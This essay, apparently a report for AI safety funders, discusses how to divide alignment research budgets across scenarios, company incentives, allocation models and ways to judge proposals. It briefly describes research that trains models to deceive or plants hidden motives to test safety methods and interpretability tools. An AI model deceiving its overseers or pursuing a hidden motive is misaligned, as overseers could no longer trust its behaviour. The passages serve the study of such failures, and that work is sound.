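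The Transformative AI Fund's managers argue that organisations are scarce as well. They cite an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, they expect there to be too few organisations able to use it. They think small, fast grants now will help people start more, because few will leave a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising. The managers are asking for donations, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Coefficient's shortage of good applications supports it.

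The Alignment Project funded fewer than one in twelve applicants, but this is weak evidence that money is scarce, because most of them failed at the first stage, when the institute assessed relevance, feasibility and the ability of the team. Of the 101 who reached the second stage, 60 received grants. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 proposals would have cost roughly £18 million. Expert reviewers will have had good reasons for rejecting some of them, but a funder could ask the institute which ones narrowly missed, and so benefit from an expensive review without repeating it. Funding these proposals is more useful now that there may be no second round for the applicants to enter.

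A funder that can evaluate research well may therefore contribute more by finding and judging projects than by giving more money to familiar ones. Other funders would do better to give through someone who can evaluate research well, ideally someone who doesn't rely on Coefficient's opinions.

### What companies will pay for anyway

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness (making a system behave acceptably in unusual situations) and 9 about safety evaluations. The other 11 covered five smaller categories, and two more had no papers.

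Companies keep some research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what commercial reasons companies have for doing each kind. A company might want a better reputation, need to comply with regulations, or hope to make its products more useful. All three are reasons to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Companies have less commercial reason to restrict a model's tendency to seek power, because a system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently.

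Some safety research could count against the company that pays for it. For example, researchers can study deception by training a small model to deceive. If they find that safety training doesn't remove the behaviour, regulators have a reason to act. A court may also be more likely to find the company negligent after an accident, because it knew about the fault.

The large number of papers on human feedback can mislead a funder, because the category includes debate and training on a weaker model's labels as well as methods that companies already use in their products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods already in use, because they pay off sooner. Debate could therefore be short of money even though its category is the best funded. The figures for interpretability need similar care, since most of those papers came from Anthropic and may reflect that company's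 history more than any general commercial incentive.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect research on deliberately misaligned models, on the risks from interactions between many AI systems, and on "safety by design", which includes formal guarantees and agent foundations. They noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, had already moved away from the field because it doubted the work would produce results in time.

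Events since then have weakened two of these predictions. Anthropic has published an account of researchers testing an interpretability tool on a model with a planted motive, which is the kind of experiment companies were predicted to avoid. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a 2026 call for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, with grants of up to $1 million. Google DeepMind and Google's philanthropic arm are among the funders. Companies now sell agents that have to work alongside other agents, so they have a stronger commercial reason to care about this research than they did in 2024.

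Safety by design has also attracted money, but mainly from outside the companies. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme pays for formal methods, and LawZero's grant from the Alignment Project is for a system designed to be safe from the start. Funding for agent foundations has changed less. A few of the Alignment Project's mathematicians may work on related questions, but the commercial case for a general theory of goals is still weak.

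The 2024 study also had no category for automated alignment research, which Anthropic had taken up by 2026. Companies have a strong reason to fund this work, because agents that can do safety research can usually do other research too. Outsiders would struggle to match them, and a funder that tried might mostly pay for something the companies would have built anyway.

Outside funders should generally avoid work that companies already fund, but safety evaluations are an exception. A company that designs its own tests has an incentive to make them easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester doesn't fully solve this, because testers who want more work may also be lenient, as financial auditors sometimes have been. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should support evaluations however much companies spend on them. The same applies to any research that shows the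 public whether a company's own checks can be trusted.

### Problems that leaders can see

Some research might be a bad use of money even if no company would pay for it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai assumes that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem appears unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders can't see or understand.

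For example, suppose a company needs two years to solve a visible problem and three to solve a hidden one, and will deploy its system as soon as the visible one is solved. If a grant pays for work that solves the visible problem in one year, the company deploys a year earlier, with even less work done on the hidden problem. If the grant pays for work that convinces the company the hidden problem is real, the company waits the full three years. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, and that work on visible problems has low or even negative value.

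Many readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if somebody showed them that it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic problems. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems would delay deployment.

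That reply keeps the argument valid, but the argument then applies to far fewer problems. One reader noted that Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre. Improving the document would then make the model safer without bringing its release forward. Even the problems that did delay companies in 2026 mostly delayed them by weeks, so solving them earlier might have saved only weeks. Dai's argument would matter much more under a law that kept dangerous systems off the market until their developers had solved a list of known problems.

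The same reader argued that the best time to work on a problem may be just after it becomes visible, because researchers can then reproduce it and test solutions. Dai had already described a related argument, which he attributed to Christiano: work on visible problems can build the skills and knowledge needed for hidden ones. Early work on human feedback, for instance, might prepare researchers to supervise systems that people can't easily judge. Dai accepts this possibility but asks whether still more obscure problems would be better to work on.

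Another reader thought the argument mostly restated familiar advice to work on what others will neglect. In that reader's view, people who study today's models also believe they are working on problems that companies can't yet see, but they disagree with Dai about which problems will become obvious on their own as AI improves. This disagreement seems to matter most to a funder. Sycophancy and jailbreaks are already obvious to companies and easy to measure. The danger that ten reassuring papers share one false assumption is much harder to see, and may remain so until after something has gone wrong. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's later list of examples, includes the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research.

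A funder who accepts the argument still has to choose whom to fund. One reader asked how anyone can tell which people working on obscure problems are making progress and which are wasting their time. A problem is obscure partly because few people can judge work on it, so the verification premise is weakest for the problems Dai would fund. Schmidt Sciences rejects proposals that don't say what would happen if they succeeded, which probably excludes some of the work Dai has in mind.

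Demonstrations are a reasonable compromise. If researchers claim to have found a hidden problem, a funder can pay them to show it to people who doubt it, then ask whether those people changed their minds. Sceptics can be persuaded of things that aren't true, so the funder should also ask them what they now expect to see, then check whether it happens. Dai also warns that a campaign for caution that relies on a single visible danger loses its case as soon as somebody claims to have removed that danger.

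### What outsiders cannot count

A funder can count grants and papers, but neither shows what companies spend internally. Delaney and colleagues left out unpublished research and counted a paper as a company's only if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there. They found no papers on risks from multiple AI systems, for example, although they knew that DeepMind had done relevant work. Papers also give little indication of cost, since one might need a few weeks of a researcher's time and another might need thousands of chips.

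Companies would struggle to produce a reliable figure for safety spending even if they wanted to. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and became one of the main ways to make a chatbot useful, so an accountant could count the same salaries as either safety or product spending.

Public information about philanthropy is incomplete too. Coefficient's billion dollars covers security and field-building as well as research, and the bulletin's compiler couldn't find out how much it gives in undisclosed grants. A funder considering a large commitment should ask Coefficient and the companies directly. They may not answer fully, but if a company says it would do the work anyway, the funder has a good reason to spend the money on something else.

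### Where the next grant could add most

The judgements below rest on incentives and on what funders say they support, because the accounts that would settle them aren't open to outsiders.

| Line of work | Likely company support | What extra money could add |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | High for methods that soon improve products, lower for debate | Experiments with human judges, especially on fuzzy tasks |
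| Weak-to-strong training | High | Studies of when a student model copies its teacher's systematic errors |
| Automated alignment research | High | Independent tests of the research that agents produce |
| Interpretability | Medium to high | University work, and tests on behaviour that nobody planted |
| Formal guarantees | Low, except in security | Specifications and tools, particularly after British funding ends in 2027 |
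| Agent foundations | Low | Salaries for theorists, if the funder can tell which ones to support |
| Governance | High for rules that suit companies, low for restraint | Policy research and advocacy that don't depend on company money |

A line of work can lack company support and still be a poor investment. Agent foundations is neglected partly because people who know it well stopped expecting it to succeed in time, and a shortage of theorists limits how much money it could use. Interpretability has far more company support, but Delaney and colleagues thought it suited universities because researchers can improve the techniques without access to the largest models.

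Some of the most useful work that extra money could fund is cheap. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI-written papers, and Carro and colleagues ran a debate experiment, without needing a company's permission or a large share of its chips. A single grant of the Alignment Project's average size could pay for many such studies. Companies have less reason to run them, since a bad result would cast doubt on research they are about to rely on.

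## Dividing a budget across scenarios

To set a budget, a funder has to combine what each line of research is worth in each scenario, how likely the scenarios are, and what others already spend. The usual advice is to hold a portfolio, meaning lines of research that don't all depend on the same assumption. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much to spend on each line.

### Where the portfolio argument came from

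Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that because nobody knew what design advanced AI would have, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Researchers who expected advanced AI to resemble current systems tended to run experiments on those systems, and researchers who didn't tended to work on theory. Few people worked on some reasonable assumptions, such as that advanced AI would consist of many separately trained parts. By this standard, the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was quite useful, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. MIRI similarly said that it pursued several research directions at once to hedge against some of the problems proving unsolvable in practice.

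Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. The company aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought the work would make the most difference. If a pessimistic scenario turned out to be true, the company would gather evidence of the danger and raise the alarm.

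A funder can use the same reasoning even though these scenarios aren't about checking, and should also give more weight to scenarios in which money can change the outcome. Neither essay gives probabilities or amounts, so a funder who agrees that foundational theory deserves a place in the portfolio could still give it 2 per cent of the budget or 40 per cent. A simple model can narrow that range if the funder is willing to write down some guesses.

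### Four lines and three scenarios

The model groups scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research into one line of work, and formal guarantees and agent foundations into another. Each line has a payoff in each scenario.

| Line of work | Wide | Partial | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight group | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Formal and foundational work | 2 | 3 | 4 |
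| Governance | 3 | 4 | 6 |

All twelve payoffs are assumptions. They loosely follow the ratings in the sections on each line, but are higher than those ratings suggest for interpretability, foundational work and governance in the failure scenario.

Let p be the probability of a scenario, v a line's payoff there, and x the amount spent on the line. The funder chooses the amounts to maximise

sum of p × v × ln(x) over all lines and scenarios,

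where ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, every doubling of spending on a line adds the same benefit, 0.69v points, so each extra pound does less than the one before.

Only one number per line affects the answer, its expected payoff e, which is the average of its three payoffs weighted by the probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.3 for wide, 0.4 for partial and 0.3 for failure, the oversight group's expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.3. The next pound spent on a line is worth e/x. If that were higher for one line than for another, the funder could do better by moving a pound between them, so in the best budget it is the same for all four. This happens when

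a line's share of the budget = its e / (sum of e over all lines).

At these middle probabilities, the four expected payoffs are 5.3, 4.1, 3.0 and 4.3, which add up to 16.7. The oversight group therefore gets 5.3/16.7, or about 32 per cent, of the budget. The table also shows the shares that an optimist and a pessimist about checking would assign.

| Probabilities (wide, partial, failure) | Oversight group | Interpretability | Formal and foundational | Governance |
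|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 45% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 32% | 25% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 18% | 23% | 24% | 35% |

(The middle row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The optimist and the pessimist disagree strongly about the world, but their budgets overlap a good deal. Both spend 23 per cent on interpretability, and neither gives any line less than 13 per cent. Switching from one budget to the other would move about 27 per cent of the money.

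Small changes in the probabilities matter even less. Updating on the 2026 evidence moved the illustrative probabilities from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to about 0.30, 0.51 and 0.19. With the updated probabilities, the shares are 34, 25, 17 and 24 per cent, so no share changes by more than about two percentage points. At the middle probabilities, even an equal split would do as well as a perfectly divided budget that was 2 per cent smaller. It is therefore probably not worth a board's time to spend months deciding whether governance should get 25 or 28 per cent.

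### Why the money spreads out

The funder in this model spreads its money only because each line has diminishing returns. Investors diversify mainly to avoid large swings in their wealth, but this funder maximises an average, so it doesn't care about swings.

If returns were constant, so that the tenth million did as much good as the first, the funder would give everything to the line with the highest expected payoff. That would be the oversight group at the optimistic and middle probabilities, and governance at the pessimistic ones. The allocation would also be far too sensitive to small changes in probability. With the partial scenario fixed at 0.4, lowering the probability of the wide scenario from 0.22 to 0.21 would move the whole budget from oversight to governance. With logarithmic returns, the same change would reduce oversight's share by about half a percentage point.

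So a lot depends on whether returns are logarithmic. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) introduces a set of essays arguing that they roughly are. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulty ranges from a week's work to a century's, and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each later group of problems takes several times the resources of the one before and brings roughly the same benefit. Each doubling of resources then produces about the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt cites American drug approvals, which grew roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially.

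The argument holds only if the benefits are fairly evenly distributed, which may not be true of alignment. If one discovery matters far more than all the others, most of the progress comes at once. Cotton-Barratt recommends treating such a case as a single problem of unknown difficulty. The expected benefit may still rise logarithmically, because each doubling of effort adds a similar chance of success, but a funder could spend for years without any results.

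The pattern also breaks down at the start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt mentions an empirical study in which the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. If alignment, a young field, has square-root returns, each line's share is proportional to the square of its expected payoff, which concentrates the budget. The optimist would then spend 65 per cent on the oversight group instead of 45, and the pessimist 46 per cent on governance instead of 35, though neither would drop a line.

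Logarithmic returns also imply, unrealistically, that a funder must give something to every line with a positive expected payoff e, however small that payoff is, because ln(x) falls without limit as spending x approaches zero. That is not a good reason to fund a weak line. A more realistic form is ln(1 + x/k), which is zero when spending is zero. The constant k sets how quickly returns diminish, and the next pound is worth e/(k + x). A funder should then skip any line whose first pound, worth e/k, would do less good than the last pound spent elsewhere.

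If k is half the budget for every line, the optimist gives 79 per cent to the oversight group, 15 to interpretability, 6 to governance and nothing to formal and foundational work. At the middle probabilities, oversight gets 45 per cent, interpretability 24, governance 27 and formal and foundational work 4. The claim that every line deserves a substantial share therefore depends largely on using the logarithm. The case for moving money from oversight to governance as checking looks less likely to work comes from the payoffs, and it holds for all of these curves.

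A single payoff can also change the division substantially. Interpretability keeps a nearly constant share because it has a payoff of 3 in the failure scenario. Someone who thinks people would misread the tools as badly as they misread everything else might set that payoff to zero. At the pessimistic probabilities, this cuts interpretability's share from 23 to 11 per cent and raises governance's to 41 per cent. For a pessimist, whether interpretability can work when checking fails deserves more attention than making the probabilities more precise.

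A less obvious assumption is that a point is worth the same in every scenario. Doubling every payoff would change nothing, but a funder who thinks far more is at stake in the failure scenario could triple only the payoffs there, which would change the middle budget to about 24, 24, 22 and 31 per cent. A funder who thinks little can be done in that scenario could argue for lowering them instead. Each scenario counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by its total payoff, so Anthropic's emphasis on the intermediate cases makes sense even for somebody who doesn't think they are the most likely.

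### Projects that fail together

The model does not account for whether lines of research fail together, which people usually care about in a portfolio. It counts only expected payoffs, so two lines with the same expected payoff get the same share, even if one always fails alongside the oversight group and the other never does. That is reasonable if every line makes its own separate contribution to safety, but wrong if safety mainly requires at least one approach to work.

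Suppose the verification premise has a 50 per cent chance of holding. An oversight project has a 40 per cent chance of success if the premise holds and none if it fails, so its overall chance is 20 per cent. If a funder backs two such projects, and they otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32.

The funder could instead combine one oversight project with a project that doesn't depend on the premise and has a 15 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

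0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.85) + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.32.

The independent project does as much good as the second oversight project, though it is less likely to succeed. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would have estimated a 36 per cent chance for the two oversight projects and preferred them.

This effect grows with the number of oversight projects. If two are already funded, an independent project needs only about an 11 per cent chance of success to match the value of a third. If four are funded, it needs less than 5 per cent to match a fifth. Adding more oversight projects can never raise the portfolio's chance of success above 50 per cent. A programme officer who ranks proposals one at a time by their chance of success will miss this and may fund only excellent projects that would all fail together.

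Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to the safety methods themselves in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition is, in effect, that the verification premise fails, which they say would undermine human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate.

They list three exceptions. Representation engineering changes a model's activations to alter its behaviour. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The first two may not qualify as exceptions, because somebody still has to judge whether a change to the activations had the intended effect, and a person who breaks up a task still has to decide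 whether to trust the answers.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and counting the conditions treats them all as equally likely and equally serious. Their most useful observation for a funder is that the methods companies can adopt cheaply share most of their weaknesses, because they all build on the same training process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but would probably produce less capable systems or cost much more, so companies in a race are unlikely to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded programmes instead. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss. The combination could still fail if a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways, because both methods are vulnerable to that.

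### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Funders who can't agree on probabilities, or don't believe anyone can estimate them, could use the minimax-regret rule. A budget's regret in a given scenario is how much less it achieves than the best budget for that scenario would have. Under the rule, funders choose the budget whose largest regret across the scenarios is as small as possible.

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates the case for splitting with an invented disease that will kill everyone in a community unless they are treated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everybody the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, it is certain to save half the community. Manski thinks one can reasonably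 argue for either choice.

For a choice between a familiar option worth W and a new one worth somewhere between L and U, with W in between, the rule is to give the new one a share of

(U − W) / (U − L).

For example, if the familiar option is worth 4 and the new one is worth between 1 and 10, the new one gets two-thirds of the money. The regret is then 2 whether the new option turns out to be worth 1 or 10. This rule splits the money even when returns are constant, whereas maximising the average would never require a split in that case. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski extends the result to a large class of problems in which welfare isn't simply proportional to the share treated.

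The table compares the three earlier budgets with the one that minimises the largest regret in the logarithmic model. The last three columns give the regret in points.

| Budget | Shares, in the same order of lines | Wide | Partial | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 45, 23, 13, 19 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Middle probabilities | 32, 25, 18, 26 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Pessimist | 18, 23, 24, 35 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
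| Smallest largest regret | 30, 21, 19, 29 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

If a funder uses the optimist's budget and the failure scenario occurs, the loss is 5.8 points, which is as bad as having a third less money and dividing it perfectly. The regret-minimising budget avoids losses that large. It is also close to the best budget for the middle probabilities, so the choice of rule matters little to a funder who holds those probabilities.

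For people with firmer beliefs, using the regret-minimising budget is as bad as losing part of the money, 6 per cent by the optimist's probabilities and 4 per cent by the pessimist's. That seems acceptable for a board whose members can't persuade one another. The rule would be a poor choice for someone with good evidence, because it ignores how likely each scenario is, so adding a far-fetched scenario could change the budget as much as adding a plausible one.

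The comparison with medicine is also limited because half a community can survive a disease, but everyone lives with the same AI systems. Manski makes this point about carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. A funder can divide its money between research and a campaign for a halt, but development will either halt or continue. Splitting the budget gives each approach some chance of success, but doesn't guarantee that half the world will be safe.

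### One funder among many

The shares given so far are for a funder that controls all spending on alignment. A small funder should instead use its money to move the field's total spending towards those shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that the field spends £1 billion a year, with £500 million for the oversight group, £250 million for interpretability, £50 million for formal and foundational work and £200 million for governance. At the middle probabilities, another million pounds adds 5.3/500, or about 0.011 points, in the oversight group, 0.016 in interpretability, 0.022 in governance and 0.060 in formal and foundational work. A small funder can leave diversification to the field as a whole, so one with £10 million should spend all of it on formal and foundational work, where it adds the most. Splitting the money according to the ideal shares would do less than half as much good.

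With these figures, the optimist and the pessimist would also spend their first £85 million on formal and foundational work, because the existing imbalance in spending affects the result more than their disagreement does. For a small funder, knowing accurately what others spend can matter more than the probabilities. For example, if companies were quietly spending another £100 million on formal methods, the first million should go to governance instead. The formula also assumes that there are theorists to hire.

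Small funders can also overfund a neglected line by all choosing it at once. If ten funders with £20 million each choose the most neglected line, it will receive £200 million. The best split of their combined money would be about £134 million for formal and foundational work, £64 million for governance and £2 million for interpretability. They can avoid this mistake by sharing their plans or deciding in turn.

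In *Doing good together*, Todd (2018) uses the term "single-player thinking" for treating other donors' actions as fixed. A grant that replaces a larger funder's grant still does some good, because it frees the larger funder to pay for something else. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the essay, argues that people with shared aims can coordinate better than people who only trade favours, because each gains when the others succeed. This applies to foundations that want safer AI, as long as they trust one another enough to reveal what they plan to reject as well as what they plan to fund.

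### What it would be worth to know

Anthropic made it a top priority to learn which of its scenarios was true. A funder can use the allocation model to estimate the value of that knowledge. If a funder at the middle probabilities could find out for certain which scenario holds before spending anything, it would choose different shares for each: in the wide scenario, 53, 21, 11 and 16 per cent; in the partial scenario, 29, 29, 18 and 24 per cent; and in the failure scenario, 7, 21, 29 and 43 per cent.

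On average, switching to the right budget would gain the funder about 1.52 points. Losing a fraction f of the budget costs 16.7 × −ln(1 − f) points, and the two are equal when

f = 1 − exp(−1.52/16.7) = 0.087.

Knowing for certain which scenario holds is worth at most about 9 per cent of the budget. If it cost more, the funder would do better to remain uncertain and spend the money on research. Most of the value comes from the chance of learning that the failure scenario holds, because using the middle budget in that scenario is as bad as losing 19 per cent of the money. The equivalent loss is 10 per cent in the wide scenario and less than 1 per cent in the partial scenario, where the middle budget is already close to the right one.

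Perfect knowledge is worth little to the funder because it has already hedged. If returns were constant, the funder would have given its whole budget to the oversight group, and perfect knowledge would be worth 22 per cent of that budget.

Suppose an imperfect test has a 60 per cent chance of a positive result in the wide scenario and a 20 per cent chance in the other two, making it much more informative than most of the evidence from 2026. At the middle probabilities, it is worth about 0.9 per cent of the budget. If the test cost £450,000, about as much as an average Alignment Project grant, a funder would need to control roughly £52 million to recover the cost by allocating its own money better. But if the researchers published the result and a field spending £1 billion responded to it, the test would be worth nearly £9 million. Small funders should therefore judge such tests by how much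 of other funders' spending the results might redirect, and should pay only for tests whose results will be public.

These figures cover only the reallocation of research money. Clear evidence that people can't check AI work might also persuade a company to delay a system or a government to restrict one. That could easily be worth more than a better division of grants. This was Anthropic's main reason for wanting evidence in the pessimistic case.

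Gan reached a similar conclusion about computing power by applying the minimax-regret rule to 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the chosen rule left the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points above what the best rule of the same kind would achieve for someone who knew the truth. The gap was much larger in the other three. At the main budget Gan considers, with customers able to use all the freed chips, not knowing whether safety work also advances capability could raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced that largest regret. So it may be more useful for a funder to find out whether a project will also make AI more capable than to measure precisely how much it helps safety. This comparison may not extend to the failure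 scenario, because Gan didn't consider cases in which safety research achieves almost nothing.

A funder also learns from its own grants. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and gives the example of a school district with a new programme to prepare pupils for high school. Under the old curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. The average under the new programme could be anything from 0 to 4, so the regret rule assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 per cent, of pupils to it. After a year, 90 per cent of the pupils in the new programme have completed a grade, so its average must be between 0.9 and 3.9 and its share of pupils rises to 40 per cent. As further results come in, the share rises to 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent.

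This works because everyone can see whether a pupil has completed a grade. Manski warns that researchers often have to measure a substitute, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks, because the outcome they care about takes too long to observe. Alignment grants have a severe version of that problem, since funders care about whether future systems will be safe. In the wide scenario, good judges could narrow the range of possible outcomes every year. In the failure scenario, years of grants might leave the range as wide as it started, or judges might narrow it around the wrong answer.

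## Judging proposals and deciding when to move money

A funder pays for research that its own staff couldn't do, so it already faces a version of the problem of checking AI work. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research and dividing resources between its directions among the important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Somebody has to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

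Julian Hazell (2026), a former grantmaker at Coefficient, guesses in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He says the job suits people who prefer breadth to depth, and that grantmakers have to defer to others a lot.

### A client who can't judge the expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares people who delegate work they don't understand to the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't convince the client that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because this client has at least found a real expert. It takes some expertise to tell experts from confident amateurs, and a client who can't see that the work has failed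 can't learn by trial and error.

A reader replied that this proves too much, because people successfully delegate mental work all the time. The reader's example was Tim Cook, who couldn't design an iPhone by himself. Wentworth answered that delegation usually works because the client could have done the work, or because the product is standardised and other experts notice when someone gets it wrong. He gave the example of his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The result was a mess. Another reader pointed out that people don't need to know how to code to see that software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to code to pick a competent developer.

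A funder is in a worse position than the uncle if it can't recognise a failed project even afterwards. But its mistakes usually do less harm than those of someone who approves a safety case, as long as nobody relies on the failed research.

Wentworth proposes that the client learn the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. For a foundation, that means hiring people who have done alignment research and giving them time to keep up with the field.

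### Theory is the hardest work to judge

People who doubt that AI work can be checked tend to favour agent foundations research, but deciding whether a theory describes the right thing requires judgement. A funder who moves money to agent foundations because it doubts that people can judge conceptual work would therefore be funding the projects it is least able to judge.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had this difficulty in 2016 when it considered a grant to MIRI. It asked four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review recent papers that MIRI considered among its best. A staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave $500,000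 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, and said one reason for giving anything was uncertainty about its own assessment.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right about this, the lukewarm reviews were almost no evidence against it. But a group that had made no progress could have made the same prediction, so the fact that it came true was no evidence that MIRI had made progress either.

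A year later, a leading machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to verify. The 2016 review had included an early version of this result, but no outside reviewer saw it because MIRI hadn't yet written it up. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy says the researcher's review was one of the main reasons it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. So one more opinion could change the decision a great deal, even after an unusually thorough process.

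Pessimists can reply that a human theorist is much closer to the funder's level than a superhuman AI would be, and hasn't been trained over thousands of rounds to please reviewers. They can also use Leike's point, which the commenter DirectedEvolution repeated under Wentworth's post, that human research is in trouble too if nobody can verify a solution. The difficulty of judging theorists is then no reason to prefer automated research. Wentworth added that people can verify more as they understand alignment better. If so, theory grants would partly pay for better judges, even if the theories failed.

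These replies justify keeping theory in the budget, but a funder should still allow for its own poor judgement. Suppose a quarter of theoretical proposals are sound, and the funder accepts 60 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the rest. Then 40 per cent of its grants go to sound work, compared with 25 per cent if it chose at random. If the funder estimated the benefit of theory by assuming it would choose perfectly, it should multiply that estimate by about 0.4, and make a similar correction for every other budget line.

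### What different reviews catch

Replication by an independent team catches lucky results, coding errors and choices that the original researchers didn't report. Alignment researchers may do little of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent. The measure is also harsh on new papers, which other teams have had little time to replicate. A funder can set aside part of a grant for a second team and ask it to use different models and tests. The second team will still miss any mistake it shares with the first, and replication can't show that a result matters for safety.

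A funder who offers a prize doesn't have to choose a researcher. DirectedEvolution argued that a non-expert can use a prize to buy even very difficult work if three conditions hold: non-experts can tell whether the work succeeded, the buyer can offer a credible and large enough reward, and some group of experts can do the work. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon, but Louis XV couldn't have used one to buy a smallpox vaccine, because nobody then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

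In alignment, prizes suit machine-checkable proofs and successful attacks on a safety method. They are less suitable for deciding which question to ask, which is much of the work in agent foundations. AI also makes it easier to produce entries. If judges wrongly accept 1 per cent of flawed entries, they will accept about one when they receive a hundred flawed entries and about ten when they receive a thousand. A prize that attracts many AI-written entries therefore needs stricter judges, or entries that a machine can check.

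Paid adversarial reviewers look for reasons to reject a piece of work, and the funder can pay them for each flaw that others confirm. Using two reviewers who don't talk to each other also gives a rough estimate of what they missed. If they find a and b flaws, with m in common, then

estimated total = a × b / m.

If one reviewer finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the reviewers find them independently. If both look in the same obvious places, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of flaw that neither would recognise. To learn about those, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them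 with AI help. The researchers would then catalogue the errors the second team missed.

A funder can also choose reviewers who disagree about how to align AI. They are more likely to question what the applicant takes for granted, though they will miss whatever both sides assume. The funder should ask them beforehand what finding would change their minds, because otherwise it may learn only which side each one is on. It also needs a rule for when they disagree about a proposal. Averaging their scores tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. Funding anything that one reviewer loves would save more unusual projects, but it gets riskier as the panel grows. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly enthusiastic about a weak proposal, and their errors are independent, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of eight reviewers will make that mistake. The funder can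 reduce this risk by naming in advance the one or two reviewers whose enthusiasm would be enough to fund a proposal.

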